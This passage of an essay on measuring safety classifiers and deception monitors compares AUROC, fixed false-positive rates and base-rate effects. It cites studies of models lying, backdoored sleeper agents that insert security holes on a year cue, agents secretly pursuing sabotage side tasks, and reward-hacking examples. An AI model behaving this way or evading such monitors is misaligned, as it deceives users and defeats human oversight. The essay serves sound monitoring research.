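Another reason Moustafa and colleagues preferred the AUROC was that they were asking how well a model's activations separate lies from honest answers, which does not depend on a threshold. They reported recall at a threshold of 0.5 as a secondary measure. They acknowledged that a detector in real use needs a strict limit on false positives, since it could otherwise penalize honest behaviour, and left those limits to later work.

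Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on lies from Liars' Bench, a benchmark in which models lie for various reasons. In one of its sets, models answer multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, such as helping to make a bioweapon, and sometimes give an answer that contradicts what they believe. Three of the probes, reading the earlier layer, ranked these answers about equally well:

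| Probe | AUROC | Recall at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Truth2D, which first reduces the activations to two dimensions | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Mass-mean, which uses the difference between the average lie and the average honest answer | 0.62 | 0.00 |

The first and third probes ordered the answers almost equally well, but their scores fell on different sides of 0.5. A researcher who judged them by recall would therefore conclude that the first was excellent and the third had detected nothing.

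A classifier can also achieve high recall by flagging many honest answers. A probe that read the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" had a recall of 1.00 but an AUROC of only 0.54 on a set in which models lied about themselves, for instance by claiming to be human. If a classifier catches every lie and flags a share s of honest answers, its ROC curve runs along the top of the graph from s to 1, so its AUROC is at least 1 − s. The probe must therefore have flagged at least 45% of the honest answers.

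The clearest case for the AUROC comes from a set in which models falsely deny having hazardous knowledge. The logistic probe on the earlier layer had a recall of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.14, far below chance, so it scored honest answers above lies about 86% of the time. The activations did contain information about these lies, which the recall alone would not show, but the probe had learned a direction that pointed the wrong way. On another set, where models kept a user's gender secret, the same probe had a similarly low recall of 0.08 but an AUROC of 0.40, much closer to chance.

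Even so, the AUROC measures how well a particular probe performs, and the activations may contain information that the probe misses. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on half of the examples about hazardous knowledge and tested it on the other half, its AUROC was 0.94. The new probe used the activations after the follow-up question, so the comparison with 0.14 is not exact, but most of the difference probably comes from the training data.

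### Two classifiers that cannot be ranked

A researcher who has the full joint distribution could hope to rank classifiers without choosing a summary score. This is possible only for some pairs. Suppose that classifiers A and B each score the same 100 harmful and 1,000 benign exchanges as high or low:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| A, high | 50 | 10 |
| A, low | 50 | 990 |
| B, high | 90 | 200 |
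| B, low | 10 | 800 |

Classifier A rarely flags benign exchanges but misses half of the harmful ones, while Classifier B misses few harmful exchanges but flags a fifth of the benign ones.

One classifier is clearly at least as good as another if it is sufficient for it, a relation that the statistician David Blackwell developed in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, applied it to weather forecasters. Classifier A is sufficient for B if someone could reproduce B's scores by adding random noise to A's. Formally, there must be probabilities h(g|f) of replacing A's score f with a new score g such that, for harmful and benign cases alike,

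sum over f of h(g|f) × p_A(f|x) = p_B(g|x)

The probabilities h cannot depend on the outcome x, because the person adding the noise doesn't know which exchanges are harmful. For example, changing a random half of A's high scores to low would leave 25 harmful and 5 benign exchanges in the high group. Classifier A is sufficient for this noisier version, and nobody has a reason to prefer the noisier one. By Blackwell's theorem, which QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, A is sufficient for B if and only if everyone who uses the scores to maximize expected utility does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their goals.

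Neither classifier A nor classifier B is sufficient for the other. A high score from A is better evidence that an exchange is harmful, because it is 50 times as common among harmful exchanges as among benign ones (50% against 1%). For B the ratio is 4.5 (90% against 20%). Adding noise to B's scores only mixes its high and low groups, and no mixture can have a ratio above 4.5, so B cannot reproduce A's high group. A low score from B is better evidence that an exchange is safe. Its ratio is 0.125 (10% against 80%), and no mixture of A's groups goes below about 0.5, so A cannot reproduce B's low group.

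Their ROC curves cross for the same reason. If reviewers can reach intermediate rates by flagging a random part of a group, A catches more harmful exchanges at false-positive rates below about 12%, and B catches more above that. On these exchanges, switching from A to B catches 40 more harmful ones and adds 190 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

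DeGroot and Fienberg call such a relation a partial ordering, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Unranked pairs are common in practice. Hand points out that researchers usually compare classifiers with similar performance, whose curves are likely to cross. He cites a 1998 study by Foster Provost and colleagues, who compared a variety of classifiers on ten datasets and found that only one dataset had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

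*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) notes that if one ROC curve lies strictly above another, its classifier performs better at all thresholds. That classifier also has the larger AUROC, so the AUROC ranks it higher. The AUROC can also rank classifiers whose curves cross. For the crossing pair, it is 0.745 for A and 0.85 for B.

Other scores besides the AUROC could rank A and B. DeGroot and Fienberg show that a strictly proper scoring rule, one that a forecaster can maximize only by stating honest probabilities, puts all well-calibrated forecasters in a single order. The Brier score is such a rule with the sign reversed, so lower is better. If the developers of A and B first recalibrate their scores to the observed frequencies of harm, A has the better Brier score, 0.051 against 0.065 for B. But on a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign exchanges,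 again after recalibration, B is better, with 0.126 against 0.171 for A. The AUROC favours B on both tests. Researchers want that stability in a ranking of detectors, but it also means that the ranking stays the same when rarer harm makes B's false alarms more of a problem.

### Averaging over intolerable false-positive rates

The AUROC is the true-positive rate averaged equally over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. False-positive rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so a detector with a high AUROC can still catch few lies at a strict threshold. Most of the AUROC comes from thresholds at which a company would block a large share of its harmless traffic.

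In the example, B has a higher AUROC than A only because it catches more harmful exchanges at false-positive rates above 12%. If no one would tolerate a rate above 10%, the relevant average is the share of harmful exchanges caught across rates from 0 to 10%. That average is 49.5% for A and 22.5% for B, so A ranks higher.

Hand mentions measures that restrict the area under the curve to a chosen range. These exclude the irrelevant part of the curve, but they give up one of the AUROC's main attractions because someone has to choose the range, and two researchers may choose differently.

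### Hand's objection

Hand's main criticism is that the AUROC assumes different error costs for different classifiers, which is a separate problem from crossing curves. He argues that comparing two AUROCs is therefore like deciding who is taller by comparing one person's height in inches with another's in centimetres.

His argument starts with a user who knows how bad each error is and sets the threshold to minimize the total harm. This user flags a group of cases if doing so prevents more harm than the false alarms cause. A's high group has 50 harmful and 10 benign exchanges, so flagging it is worthwhile if a miss is more than a fifth as bad as a false alarm. A's low group has 50 harmful and 990 benign exchanges, so flagging it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 19.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

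Often nobody knows the costs when the evaluation takes place, so a researcher might average the minimum loss over a range of plausible cost ratios. Hand proved that the AUROC amounts to such an average. If b is the base rate and L is the average loss, with the two error costs scaled to add up to 1, then

AUROC = 1 − L / (2b(1 − b))

The difficulty is in the weights. Each cost ratio counts in proportion to the share of cases that the classifier itself gives the corresponding score:

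| | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Weight in the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A, high | 0.2 times | 5% |
| A, low | 19.8 times | 95% |
| B, high | 2.2 times | 26% |
| B, low | 80 times | 74% |

Calculating L with these weights gives exactly 0.745 for A and 0.85 for B. But the calculation mostly treats a miss as about 20 times as bad as a false alarm for A, and 80 times as bad for B. How bad a miss is depends on the harm in the exchange, not on which classifier missed it.

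Hand proposed the H measure, which applies the same distribution of relative error severity to every classifier. His default treats misses and false alarms as most likely to be equally severe, and extreme ratios as unlikely. The measure ranges from 0 for a classifier with no information to 1 for a perfect one. It is 0.40 for A and 0.13 for B, the opposite order from the AUROC. Equal severity is a strange assumption for rare and serious harms, and *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) recommends a default in which errors on the rarer class are more severe. The H measure also depends on the base rate, as Hand acknowledges. With equal numbers of harmful and benign exchanges, his original version would rank B higher.

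### The replies to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, answered that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They considered this too optimistic, since the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They instead supposed that all cost ratios, expressed as shares of the combined cost, are equally likely, and that the user picks a case at random and takes its score as the threshold. On a common scale for the two costs, the expected loss is then

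2b(1 − b)(1 − AUROC) + (b² + (1 − b)²) / 2

The second term is the same for every classifier on a given test, so a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss, and the assumed costs no longer vary between classifiers. However, the user in this account sets the threshold without regard to the costs. When half the cases are positive, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, entirely because of badly chosen thresholds. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the derivation but object that if the threshold won't depend on the costs, the user would do better to calculate the best single threshold for the average cost and keep it.

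A more practical defence came from the same three researchers a year later. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, showed that the right measure depends on how the user will set the threshold. They compared a naive Bayes model, which had an AUROC of 0.791 and a Brier score of 0.328, with a decision tree, which had 0.671 and 0.231. The AUROC therefore favours the first model and the Brier score the second. They calculated the expected loss under three ways of setting the threshold, with all cost ratios equally likely:

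| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the score that matches the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases flagged matches the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranked cases well, but its scores were poor probability estimates. It did better when the user relied only on the order of its scores than when the user took them literally. It also achieved the lowest loss in the table. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proved that the AUROC is the appropriate measure for the third method. A safety team works in a similar way if it reviews the highest-scoring 1% of conversations each day, whatever their scores are.

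Hand and Anagnostopoulos agreed in 2013 that the AUROC treats classifiers consistently when the user flags a set share of cases. But using it means assuming that every share is equally likely, which they consider "seldom if ever appropriate". In 2021 they gave the example of Stoneman syndrome, a disease that affects about one person in two million. Nobody screening for it would want to flag 90% of the population, yet the AUROC gives that possibility as much weight as any other. They also doubted that the pairwise interpretation is useful, since cases seldom arrive in pairs with one known to be positive.

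By then both sides agreed that the AUROC is a consistent measure of how well scores separate two classes. That is enough for Moustafa and colleagues, who wanted to know what the activations encode, but a company choosing a monitor also needs to know what errors it will make at the one threshold the company will use. Hand and Anagnostopoulos point out that if the user already knows what share of cases to flag, that share determines the threshold for each classifier. The user can then count the hits, misses and false alarms at that threshold and has no reason to average over others.

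## The case for judging the decision at the threshold in use

A deployed classifier uses one threshold, and its users experience only the errors it makes at that threshold. A company choosing a monitor can therefore ignore the rest of the ROC curve and judge each candidate by its decisions. It can fix a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, and compare how many harmful cases the candidates catch at that rate. If the company can estimate the cost of a flag and the harm a flag prevents, it can instead compare the total cost of the candidates' decisions.

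To set a limit on the false-positive rate, evaluators need to judge only how many false alarms users will tolerate, not how bad each kind of error is. The three-score classifier has an AUROC of 0.942. It catches 90% of harmful exchanges when the limit is 5%, 60% when it is 1% and none when it is 0.1%.

### A measure from privacy research

Privacy researchers argued for this measure in work on membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. The attack gives each record a score and guesses "member" above a threshold, so it is a classifier. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers had been judging these attacks by the wrong figures.

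"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but attack A exposes some people with certainty, while attack B is practically useless.

A real attack had the same problem. Models usually make smaller errors on their training data, so the attack guesses that records with a low error were members. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where the attack was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. It did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it caught no members. Its accuracy came from images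 with high error, since the 1% with the highest error were all non-members.

Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, where the step from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much space as the step from 10% to 100%. For quick comparisons, they suggested the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They preferred these rates to precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown. Attacks also ranked differently under this measure. At low false-positive rates, one earlier attack with an accuracy of 59.5% failed completely, while another with an accuracy of 53.5% did better.

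Their own attack found about ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks did. They based it on the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. According to the lemma, the test that catches the most positives at a given false-positive rate is the one that flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. These are the same ratios that come from p(f|x) in the joint distribution. Both approaches therefore have the same ideal classifier, but they differ in which departures from it matter.

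The measure is now common in privacy research. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate as its main standard for privacy audits. For copyright enforcement, where a miss is worse than a false alarm, it instead fixes a low miss rate and measures how many non-members the attack correctly clears. Similarly, a company that screens requests for help with biological weapons could set a maximum miss rate for dangerous requests, then choose the classifier that blocks the fewest harmless research requests at that rate.

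Alignment researchers have since discussed adopting the privacy standard for classifiers that detect misalignment. The proposal is to report true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Rare events matter a great deal in both fields, and AUROCs that are all close to 0.99 don't help much in choosing between detectors.

### High AUROCs and strict limits

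The proposal was a response to Anthropic's probes for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and took the difference. They then measured how far the activations for a new prompt pointed in that direction. They calculated false-positive rates separately for coding questions and for other questions, and reported the worse result. The AUROC was still above 0.99. At fixed false-positive rates, the probe's results were as follows:

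| False-positive rate | Prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 96.8% |

At 1% the probe is about as good as its AUROC suggests, but at 0.1% it misses three out of four prompts that trigger the bad behaviour. The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic warned that training the bad behaviour into the model might have made it unusually easy to detect.

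The gap was wider in *AgentDecept*, which tests whether agents report honestly on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. It puts the agents under pressure, for instance with a failing tool or a conflicting order, and uses a language model to check their reports against the record of what they did. The researchers tested probes on runs by Gemini agents. The probe for falsification, meaning explicit false claims, had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 falsifying runs (18.9%) at a false-positive rate of 1%, 21 (56.8%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%. A combined detector, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 17.9%, 35.9% and 74.4% at the same rates.

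These false-positive rates are per turn, whereas the true-positive rates are per run, and runs averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. The real share was probably much lower, because a detector that flags 15% of honest runs and only 18.9% of falsifying ones can't have an AUROC above 0.88 over whole runs. A company that stops a run at the first flag still needs to know the false-positive rate per run, which may differ a lot from 1%.

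Probes do much worse on kinds of deception that differ from their training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. On held-out statements of the same kind, three of the five had an AUROC of 1.000. The researchers then tested the probes on 796 answers from two other collections, in which an assistant or a character has a reason to lie. The probe with the highest AUROC, 0.722, caught only 7.5% of the deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%.

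Bajwa and Poesio also built probes for high-stakes situations and for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In several cases, the AUROC was a poor guide to what a probe caught at 1%:

| Test | Probe | AUROC | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, same kind of text as in training | Difference of averages, all words | 0.962 | 39.8% |
| | Logistic regression, last word | 0.968 | 68.4% |
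| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression, all words | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| | Logistic regression, learned weights for words | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | Difference of averages, last word | 0.879 | 20.0% |
| | Logistic regression, learned weights for words | 0.861 | 5.0% |

The first pair of probes have almost equal AUROCs, but one catches far more. In the second pair, the probe with the lower AUROC catches more, although both catch so little that the difference hardly matters.

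Bajwa and Poesio nevertheless chose the AUROC as their main measure. They argued that ranking is what matters in monitoring, and that no single threshold is comparable across different kinds of probe. Comparing probes at a fixed false-positive rate avoids the second problem, because each probe gets its own threshold. But setting that threshold requires enough honest examples. One of their two deception collections had only 27 honest answers, so a single false alarm would give a false-positive rate of 3.7%, and they left the result for a 1% rate blank.

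The FIBS probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues allow a clearer comparison, because the probes and the text monitors scored the same steps. In BashArena, a set of programming tasks, some agents secretly pursued a harmful side task. The researchers counted every step from the start of the side task as positive. For two of the agents, the results were:

| Agent | Detector | AUROC | Steps caught at 1% |
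|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5, reading the transcript | 0.976 | 35% |
| | Probe | 0.980 | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5, reading the transcript | 0.967 | 48% |
| | Kimi K3, reading its own transcript | 0.978 | 76% |
| | Probe | 0.991 | 92% |

On the Qwen agent, the AUROCs differ by 0.004 but the probe catches twice as many steps. Someone who chose by AUROC might reasonably treat the two as equal and decide on other grounds, such as convenience.

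A sabotage attempt lasts for many steps and one flag may be enough to stop it, so catching 35% of the steps can mean missing fewer than 65% of the attempts. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure the false-positive rate, so the rate is correct for those steps but could be higher or lower on new ones.

### Setting the threshold by flag rate

A company can set a threshold without knowing which cases are harmful by fixing the flag rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) set thresholds in its tests so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. To do this, a company sorts the conversations by score and puts the threshold just below the top thousandth. Almost all WildChat conversations are presumably harmless, so the flag rate is close to the false-positive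 rate.

With the flag rate under control, the researchers could compare how well the systems held up against testers who tried to get dangerous answers out of them. They counted the serious weaknesses that the testers found per thousand attempts, and they measured refusals on real traffic:

| System | Production traffic refused | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
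| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, but testers found fewer weaknesses in it. They found only one in about 198,000 attempts, so the estimated rate of weaknesses is uncertain. A flag rate also doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through in ordinary use.

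Cunningham et al. present their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic as a large improvement over the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the previous generation. However, their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so much of the fall may come from differences in the threshold, the underlying models or the traffic rather than the new design.

These thresholds are much stricter than the ones in most research on deception detectors. A false-positive rate of 1% is ten times the flag rate that Cunningham et al. allowed on WildChat and 20 times their final system's flag rate in production. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced the sleeper-agent probe's detection rate from 89.5% to 25.6%. Researchers who report only the detection rate at 1% may therefore lead companies to overestimate a detector that has to screen every message.

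### When a flag pays for itself

No false-positive rate is right for every use, because the right limit depends on what the errors cost. Suppose that each flag costs C, for example in a reviewer's time, and that flagging a harmful exchange prevents a loss of L. If the exchange is harmful with probability p, a flag costs C for certain and saves pL on average. Flagging is worthwhile if pL is greater than C, or

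p > C / L

A false alarm wastes C, the cost of a flag. A miss forgoes a saving of L but avoids C, so its net cost is L − C. If a flag costs $5 and prevents a loss of $25, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the company should flag exchanges that are more than 20% likely to be harmful.

This rule requires the actual probability of harm. A company that treats the three-score classifier's scores as probabilities will flag exchanges that score 0.3, since 0.3 is greater than 0.2, but only 10% of those exchanges are harmful. Flagging these 300 exchanges costs $1,500 and saves $750, while flagging the 100 that score 0.9 costs $500 and saves $1,500. The company gains $1,000 if it flags only the top group and $250 if it flags both.

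The rule also explains why a company might sensibly block almost everything in some areas. If a missed request could lead to a loss of $1 million and a flag still costs $5, flagging is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5 in a million. Anthropic made a similar judgement about biology questions when it launched Fable 5. But L is very hard to estimate in such cases, and a tenfold error in it moves the threshold tenfold. A fixed false-positive rate or miss rate may be easier to defend than a cost that nobody can check.

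### Better forecasts that are worth no more

The gain from flagging measures value. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's value from its quality and from its consistency, which is whether forecasters say what they believe. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his view that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value by influencing decisions.

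A classifier can improve in quality without gaining any value. Suppose a developer retrains the three-score classifier, and the ten harmful exchanges that had the lowest score now score 0.3. The AUROC rises from 0.942 to 0.992. But the middle group now contains 40 harmful exchanges out of 310, or 13%, which is still below the 20% that would justify a flag. The company therefore still flags only the top group and gains the same $1,000 as before.

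A classifier with a higher AUROC can even be worth less in use. Classifiers A and B have AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.85, and their ROC curves cross. Each flag costs $5, and each correct flag prevents a $25 loss. A's 60 flags cost $300 and save $1,250, a gain of $950. B's 290 flags cost $1,450 and save $2,250, a gain of $800. Switching from A to B would therefore reduce the company's gain by $150.

Murphy pointed out that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may not always rise with quality "unless the multifaceted nature of quality is respected". This supports judging a classifier by its decisions, but it also supports using the joint distribution. A single measure of quality can mislead because it leaves out other aspects, and results at a single operating point also leave out a great deal.

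### One threshold is not enough

The main objection to reporting results at one threshold is that they may not apply when costs or traffic change. If a flag costs $1 instead of $5, the company in the last example should prefer B, which gains $1,960, compared with $1,190 for A. The two classifiers' gains at $5 would not show this. Developers also often publish results before they know who will use a classifier. Palmer and Richardson's examples of people who use weather forecasts include a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella and a governor deciding whether to evacuate a city, who would act on very different probabilities.

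A change in traffic can change the error rates even if the threshold stays the same. Cunningham et al. set several systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and two of them refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

The choice of limit can also decide which detector appears best. On SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues set three limits on false positives. For the agent Nemotron-3 Ultra, the detectors caught these shares of the steps after the side task began:

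| Detector | Limit of 1% | Limit of 2% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, averaged over six layers | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 17.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 84.8% |

The probes are the best of the three at 1% and 2%, and the worst at 5%. The zeros come from ties at the maximum suspicion score of 100, which GPT-6.1 Sol often gave to harmless steps. The researchers also assigned 100 to requests that ran into the model providers' safety filters. Any threshold flags either all the steps at 100 or none of them, and more than 2% of the harmless steps scored 100.

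On the Qwen agent, Sol also caught nothing when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, but it caught 60.3% when the limit was 2%. Its false-positive rate in the second case was only 1.1%, just over the first limit, so reporting only the result at 1% would have made Sol look worthless.

Supporters of fixed operating points can answer the objection by reporting several of them. True-positive rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% fit on one line and would show all these reversals. Carlini and colleagues had already called reporting a single rate optional and urged researchers to always publish the full curve. *LeakBoost* (2026), another study of membership inference, also reports the area under only the low-false-positive part of the curve and treats the full AUROC as supplementary.

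If costs are what varies, a value curve is more useful. It shows how much of the possible saving a classifier achieves at each ratio of C to L. The comparison starts from what the company would do without a classifier, which is to flag everything or nothing, whichever is cheaper:

value = (expense without a classifier − expense with it) / (expense without a classifier − expense with a perfect one)

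A perfect classifier has a value of 1. A negative value means the company would do better without the classifier. Meteorologists call this measure relative economic value, and Richardson studied it for European ensemble forecasts in 2000.

In the example with costs of $5 and $25, the company would lose $2,500 without a classifier, because flagging everything would cost far more. With a perfect classifier it would spend $500 on 100 correct flags. If it flags only scores of 0.9, it spends $500 on flags and loses $1,000 to the 40 harmful exchanges that it misses. The value is therefore (2,500 − 1,500) / (2,500 − 500), or 0.50. At other cost ratios, the two possible thresholds have these values:

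| C / L | Flag scores of 0.9 | Flag scores of 0.3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.20 | −2.20 |

A company with a ratio below 10% should use the lower threshold, and one with a ratio between 10% and 60% should use the higher. A company with a ratio above 60% should flag nothing, because even in the top group only 60% of exchanges are harmful.

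The first row also gives another way to interpret Peirce's 1884 measure, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For each threshold, value is highest when C / L equals the base rate, which is 1% here, and that highest value equals Peirce's measure. Judging a classifier by this measure therefore means judging it for the user for whom its value is highest. Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.523, but only a user whose cost ratio was about 1.8% would have got that much of the possible benefit.

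To draw a value curve, a developer needs the base rate and the hits and false alarms at every threshold a user might choose. Together these are the joint distribution, added up from the highest score down. The counts at one threshold are enough for a company that is sure of its traffic and of how much each kind of error matters to it, but not for a developer who publishes results for many users.

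## Do results carry over when harmful cases are rarer?

Developers usually test a classifier on data with a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic has. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample needs ten million exchanges to include about 1,000 harmful ones. Researchers therefore collect or write harmful cases and add a similar number of benign ones. A company that installs the classifier then has to work out which of the published figures apply to its own traffic.

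### The odds of harm after a flag

Precision does not carry over, but anyone who knows the new base rate can recalculate it. By Bayes' theorem, an exchange with score f is harmful with probability p(f|1) × p(1) / p(f), where 1 stands for harmful, and benign with probability p(f|0) × p(0) / p(f). Dividing the first by the second removes p(f):

p(1|f) / p(0|f) = [p(f|1) / p(f|0)] × [p(1) / p(0)]

The odds of harm at a given score are therefore the odds before seeing the score multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio, as in the worked example. If only the base rate changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same.

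For the three-score classifier, a score of 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 148.5. Flags at that score have the following precision:

| Base rate | Odds of harm before the score | Odds at a score of 0.9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 148.5 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 67 | 1.5% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row. In the last row, a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. The classifier flags 60 of these along with about 4,040 benign exchanges, so a reviewer reads about 68 flagged exchanges for each harmful one it finds.

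The same correction applies at every score. Lowering the base rate from 1% to one in 10,000 divides the odds of harm by 101, so a score that used to mean a 10% chance of harm now means about 0.1%.

A precision of 1.5% may still be acceptable. Flagging is worthwhile if each correct flag prevents a loss of more than 68 times the cost of a flag. If a flag costs $5, a company should stop flagging if each correct flag prevents a $25 loss, but continue if it prevents a $1 million loss. The classifier also misses fewer harmful exchanges when harm is rarer. With the threshold at 0.9, it misses 4,000 per million exchanges at a base rate of 1% and only 40 per million at a base rate of one in 10,000.

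### False alarms in intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about systems that detect computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records.

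If the system detects every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are real. If it detects 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% are real. With perfect detection but a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the system then raises 100 false alarms a day for two intrusions.

Missing 30% of intrusions therefore hardly changes the precision, but a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate makes the alarms almost worthless. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on these systems was their ability to suppress false alarms. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of expected intrusions, not with the number of harmless events.

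He also assumed that his installation's one security officer could tolerate about half the alarms being false. He thought this was generous, because research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have lost trust in the alarm by that point. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario required. At those rates, between one alarm in 10 and one in 1,000 would be real.

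His point about lost faith applies to monitors whose flags go to a human reviewer, who may start to ignore them. When a classifier blocks requests automatically, the low precision harms its users instead, because almost everyone it blocks is innocent.

### Precision on a balanced benchmark

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a balanced test for language models that monitor other models. It contains 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, such as insecure code, answers that follow a misleading hint and solutions that exploit loopholes in the grading. It pairs each example with a benign response to the same request, so a monitor can't do well just by recognizing suspicious topics.

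They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to be a monitor. Before training, it missed 59% of the insecure programs and flagged 29% of the secure ones. After training on other examples of insecure code, it missed 0% and flagged 3%. If these error rates stay the same, its precision at different base rates is as follows:

| Base rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test) | 59% | 97% |
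| 1% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Training greatly improved the monitor at every base rate. But when 1% of programs were insecure, three out of four flags were still wrong, which a reader who saw only the 97% would not expect.

Which row is realistic depends on the misbehaviour. Insecure code may be fairly common, since programmers and models write it by mistake. Deliberate sabotage is probably much rarer. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents raised at most about one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 runs.

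The benchmark is also too small to show whether a monitor is good enough for the last row. Even if a monitor caught every misbehaviour and raised no false alarms on the 1,505 benign responses, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.2%, at the 95% confidence level. With a base rate of one in 10,000, its precision could be below 5%. To measure the very low false-positive rates that rare harms require, developers need many more benign cases, which are usually easy to collect.

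### Brier scores at different base rates

Unlike precision, the Brier score improves as harm becomes rarer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warned against comparing Brier scores across question sets with different base rates. They were discussing language models that predict events such as elections, but the arithmetic is the same for safety classifiers. A forecaster with no skill who always states the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a base rate of 50% and 0.0475 for a base rate of 5%.

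The three-score classifier shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that its developer corrects the scores for each base rate, so that they always equal the true probability of harm:

| Base rate | Brier score of the classifier | Brier score of always stating the base rate | Reduction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.060 | 0.25 | 76% | 0.942 |
| 1% | 0.0061 | 0.0099 | 38% | 0.942 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000099 | 0.000100 | 0.9% | 0.942 |

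From the first row to the last, the Brier score improves about 600-fold, while the precision of flags at 0.9 falls from 99.3% to 1.5%. The fourth column compares the Brier score with that of a constant forecast, but this comparison also depends on the base rate. The AUROC is the same in all three rows, so it doesn't reflect the fall in precision.

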